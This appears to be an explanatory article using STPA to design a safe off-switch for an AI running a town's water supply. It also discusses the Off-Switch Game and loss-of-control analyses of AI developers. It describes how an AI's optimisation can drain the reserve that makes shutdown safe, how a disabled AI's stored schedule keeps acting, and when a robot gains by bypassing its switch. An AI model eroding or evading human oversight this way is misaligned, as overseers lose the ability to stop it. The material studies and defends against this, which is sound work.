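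Even a big tank can leave the operator little time to take over, because the AI saves money by letting the level fall until electricity gets cheaper. If it runs a 10,000 m³ tank down to 500 m³ every evening, the operator might have twenty hours in the morning but only one hour at night. The AI is doing its job well, but it is using up the reserve that makes it safe to switch the AI off. The designers therefore have to work out the takeover time from the lowest level of the day rather than the size of the tank.

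### How fast the water can stop

A long pipe full of moving water has a lot of momentum. If a valve closes suddenly, the water piles up against it and the pressure rises, which engineers call water hammer. Joukowsky's formula gives the size of the rise:

pressure rise = density × wave speed × change in flow speed

Water has a density of 1,000 kg/m³. If pressure waves travel through the pipe at 1,000 m/s, abruptly stopping a flow of 1 m/s raises the pressure by 1,000 × 1,000 × 1 = 1,000,000 pascals, or about 10 bar. A main that normally runs at 6 bar would briefly reach 16 bar, which could burst an old pipe.

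The pressure rises by the full amount only if the flow stops before the wave has travelled to the far end of the pipe and back. In a 3-kilometre main, that round trip takes 6 seconds. If the flow falls evenly over a minute instead, the rise is about a tenth as large, or 1 bar. Many valves hardly reduce the flow until they are nearly shut, so the controller has to close them especially slowly at the end. Stopping a pump suddenly lowers the pressure just downstream, which can let dirty groundwater in through leaks.

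The tank limits how long a takeover may last, and the pipes limit how fast the equipment may move. These limits hardly conflict in this town, because at a net outflow of 500 m³ per hour, an extra minute uses only about 8 m³ of water. The switch can therefore cut off the AI's commands at once while the local controllers bring the valves and pumps to their new settings gradually, much like a category 1 stop on a factory machine.

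### From causes to design constraints

STPA's last step covers two kinds of causes. The first kind leads a person or computer to give the wrong command or fail to give the right one. The operator might leave the AI on because a stuck sensor shows a full tank, because the procedure doesn't say who may disable the AI, or because a colleague got into trouble for disabling it last year.

The right command can also have no effect for other reasons. Suppose the AI sends out a full day's schedule every midnight. If an operator disables it at noon, it sends nothing new, but the local controllers keep following the rest of the schedule stored in their memory. Every part works as specified, and the operator believes the AI is off.

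Together, the scenarios and the two calculations give the designers a list of constraints:

1. The AI must not draw the tank below 1,400 m³, and the local controllers must enforce this limit themselves.
2. When the operator disables the AI, the local controllers must delete its stored schedule and run the pumps according to the tank's level.
3. The AI must lose its access immediately, but the flow in a long main must take at least a minute to stop.
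4. The local controllers must complete or reverse any half-finished switch between supply lines.
5. The operator must have a tank gauge that works without the AI.
6. The AI must stay off until a named person has confirmed that the fault is fixed.
7. The water company must time a takeover by hand every year and raise the reserve if the crew needs more than 80 minutes.

The first two constraints work like runtime assurance, with a simple level controller as the fallback. It would take over in seconds, so the 1,400 m³ reserve is for a night when that controller also fails. A town whose tank holds only 500 m³ could not meet the first constraint. It would have to build a bigger tank, keep a technician at the pumps, or not let the AI control them.

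### The off-switch game

The constraints make disabling the AI less harmful. A well-known model from game theory, with some changes, can show why that matters to anyone relying on human oversight.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies whether a robot would have a reason to leave its off switch working. The robot tries to do what is best for a human but isn't sure what that is. It can act at once, which bypasses the switch; switch itself off, which has a value of zero; or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off.

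If the human always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives. The human presses the switch only if the action would do more harm than good, and in that case being off serves the robot's own aim better. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either helpful or harmful overall.

The model measures an action's value relative to being off, so setting the value of "off" at zero is mathematically sound. But a zero in both cases doesn't show that leaving a town without water is much worse than leaving a laboratory robot idle. The following extension adds an explicit term for the harm of being off. It is for illustration and doesn't come from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues.

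Suppose an action is equally likely to be worth +6 or −10. Acting at once is worth (6 − 10) / 2 = −2 on average. If the robot waits, the result depends on the cost of being off:

| Cost of being off | What the human does about the bad action | Average value of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Stops it | (6 + 0) / 2 = 3 |
| 4 | Stops it | (6 − 4) / 2 = 1 |
| 12 | Allows it, because −10 is better than −12 | (6 − 10) / 2 = −2 |

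With a cost of 12, the human will never press the switch, even though it works and they are free to press it. Human oversight therefore achieves no more than letting the robot act unsupervised. The robot also no longer gains anything by leaving the switch working, because waiting and acting are worth the same.

Reducing the loss from switching off from 12 to 4 raises the value of oversight from −2 to 1 without any change to the robot. The water reserve and the level controller do the same for the town. They also help if the operator overestimates the loss, because a fallback that worked in last month's drill is easier to trust.

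The original paper also covers people who make mistakes, such as a toddler riding to preschool in a driverless car, who shouldn't be given an off switch. If the robot is confident about what to do and doubts the human's judgement, it can do better by ignoring the human. Making the robot less certain gives it more reason to accept correction, but too much uncertainty makes it less useful. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the results to any pattern of beliefs and human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

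The robot in the game is idealised, and it is an open question how closely today's AI models resemble it. The game also does not account for time, while in the town every minute of waiting can use up water.

### Analyses of AI developers

Analysts have started to apply STPA to AI companies themselves. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) examines a generic developer whose own engineers use an AI agent to write code, with safeguards reconstructed from public documents. The paper defines loss of control as being unable to limit, check, reverse or halt the AI's changes soon enough to prevent serious harm.

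A "Kill Instance" command stops one running copy of the AI. In one of the unsafe control actions that Carlucci and colleagues discuss, the company's safety staff give this command after the AI has already produced harmful output. The staff might have recognised the problem but had to wait for an internal decision, or a warning might have been stuck in a queue. Carlucci and colleagues note that both Anthropic and OpenAI describe reviewing their agents' work after a session ends. By then, the new code may already be in use.

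OpenAI had a similar delay in the summer of 2026, when it began stopping its test agents 22 days after an alert. This supports the scenario, though delay is one of the easier problems to foresee.

The researchers also used a related method to look for missing responsibilities in published safety plans. The plans mentioned the power to pause or restrict an AI but didn't name anyone who held it. One named role could expand the AI's use, but no role had the power to reduce it. Companies may have assigned these powers internally, but outsiders can't check.

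A third method, which looks at how ordinary work can weaken safeguards, revealed that when a company replaces its model overnight, its monitoring is still set for the old one. The town could have the same problem. If its supplier updated the AI and the new version drained the tank faster, a warning set for the old version might come too late.

Carlucci and colleagues rejected fault trees for this work because the method focuses on failed parts and assumes a clear triggering event, which a gradual loss of control may not have. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) makes a similar point about control loops in which every part works properly.

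Song and colleagues note that engineers in nuclear safety and aircraft control often use structured methods like this one to analyse risks that haven't yet occurred, but that people assessing AI risks don't yet use them widely.

### What the method can't tell

STPA gives no probabilities. Leveson and Thomas consider this reasonable, since software and people don't fail at random the way a worn valve does, and even estimates for hardware can be badly wrong. A battery manufacturer calculated that its aircraft batteries would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two of them malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. Carlucci and colleagues declined to rank their findings, because public documents don't contain the data needed to estimate how likely or severe each one is.

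The results also depend on who does the analysis. Carlucci and colleagues expect that other analysts using the same documents would draw different diagrams and find different hazards. They used AI language models to suggest some of the scenarios and warn that this can skew what gets considered. In *STPA Scenarios New Approach*, Thomas (2024) says that people need training and practice with a qualified instructor to become proficient. He later presented a more formal way of writing scenarios in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025), partly to help beginners who get stuck and to make gaps easier to find.

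The list of four types helps make the work more systematic. In a note for a Japanese industry association, 向山 (2025) warns that analysts who skip it and invent scenarios straight from the diagram may take a one-sided view and leave large gaps. The handbook calls the four types provably complete, but this means only that no category is missing. Analysts can consider all four for the town's switch and still miss the schedule stored in the local controllers.

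STPA's lack of probabilities matters most when money is short. If the town can afford either a bigger tank or a separate gauge, STPA shows what each would prevent but not which would prevent more harm. Failure-on-demand figures can help estimate how likely the gauge is to fail when needed. A timed drill on an ordinary night is probably the best available evidence of how likely an operator is to hesitate at 11 p.m.
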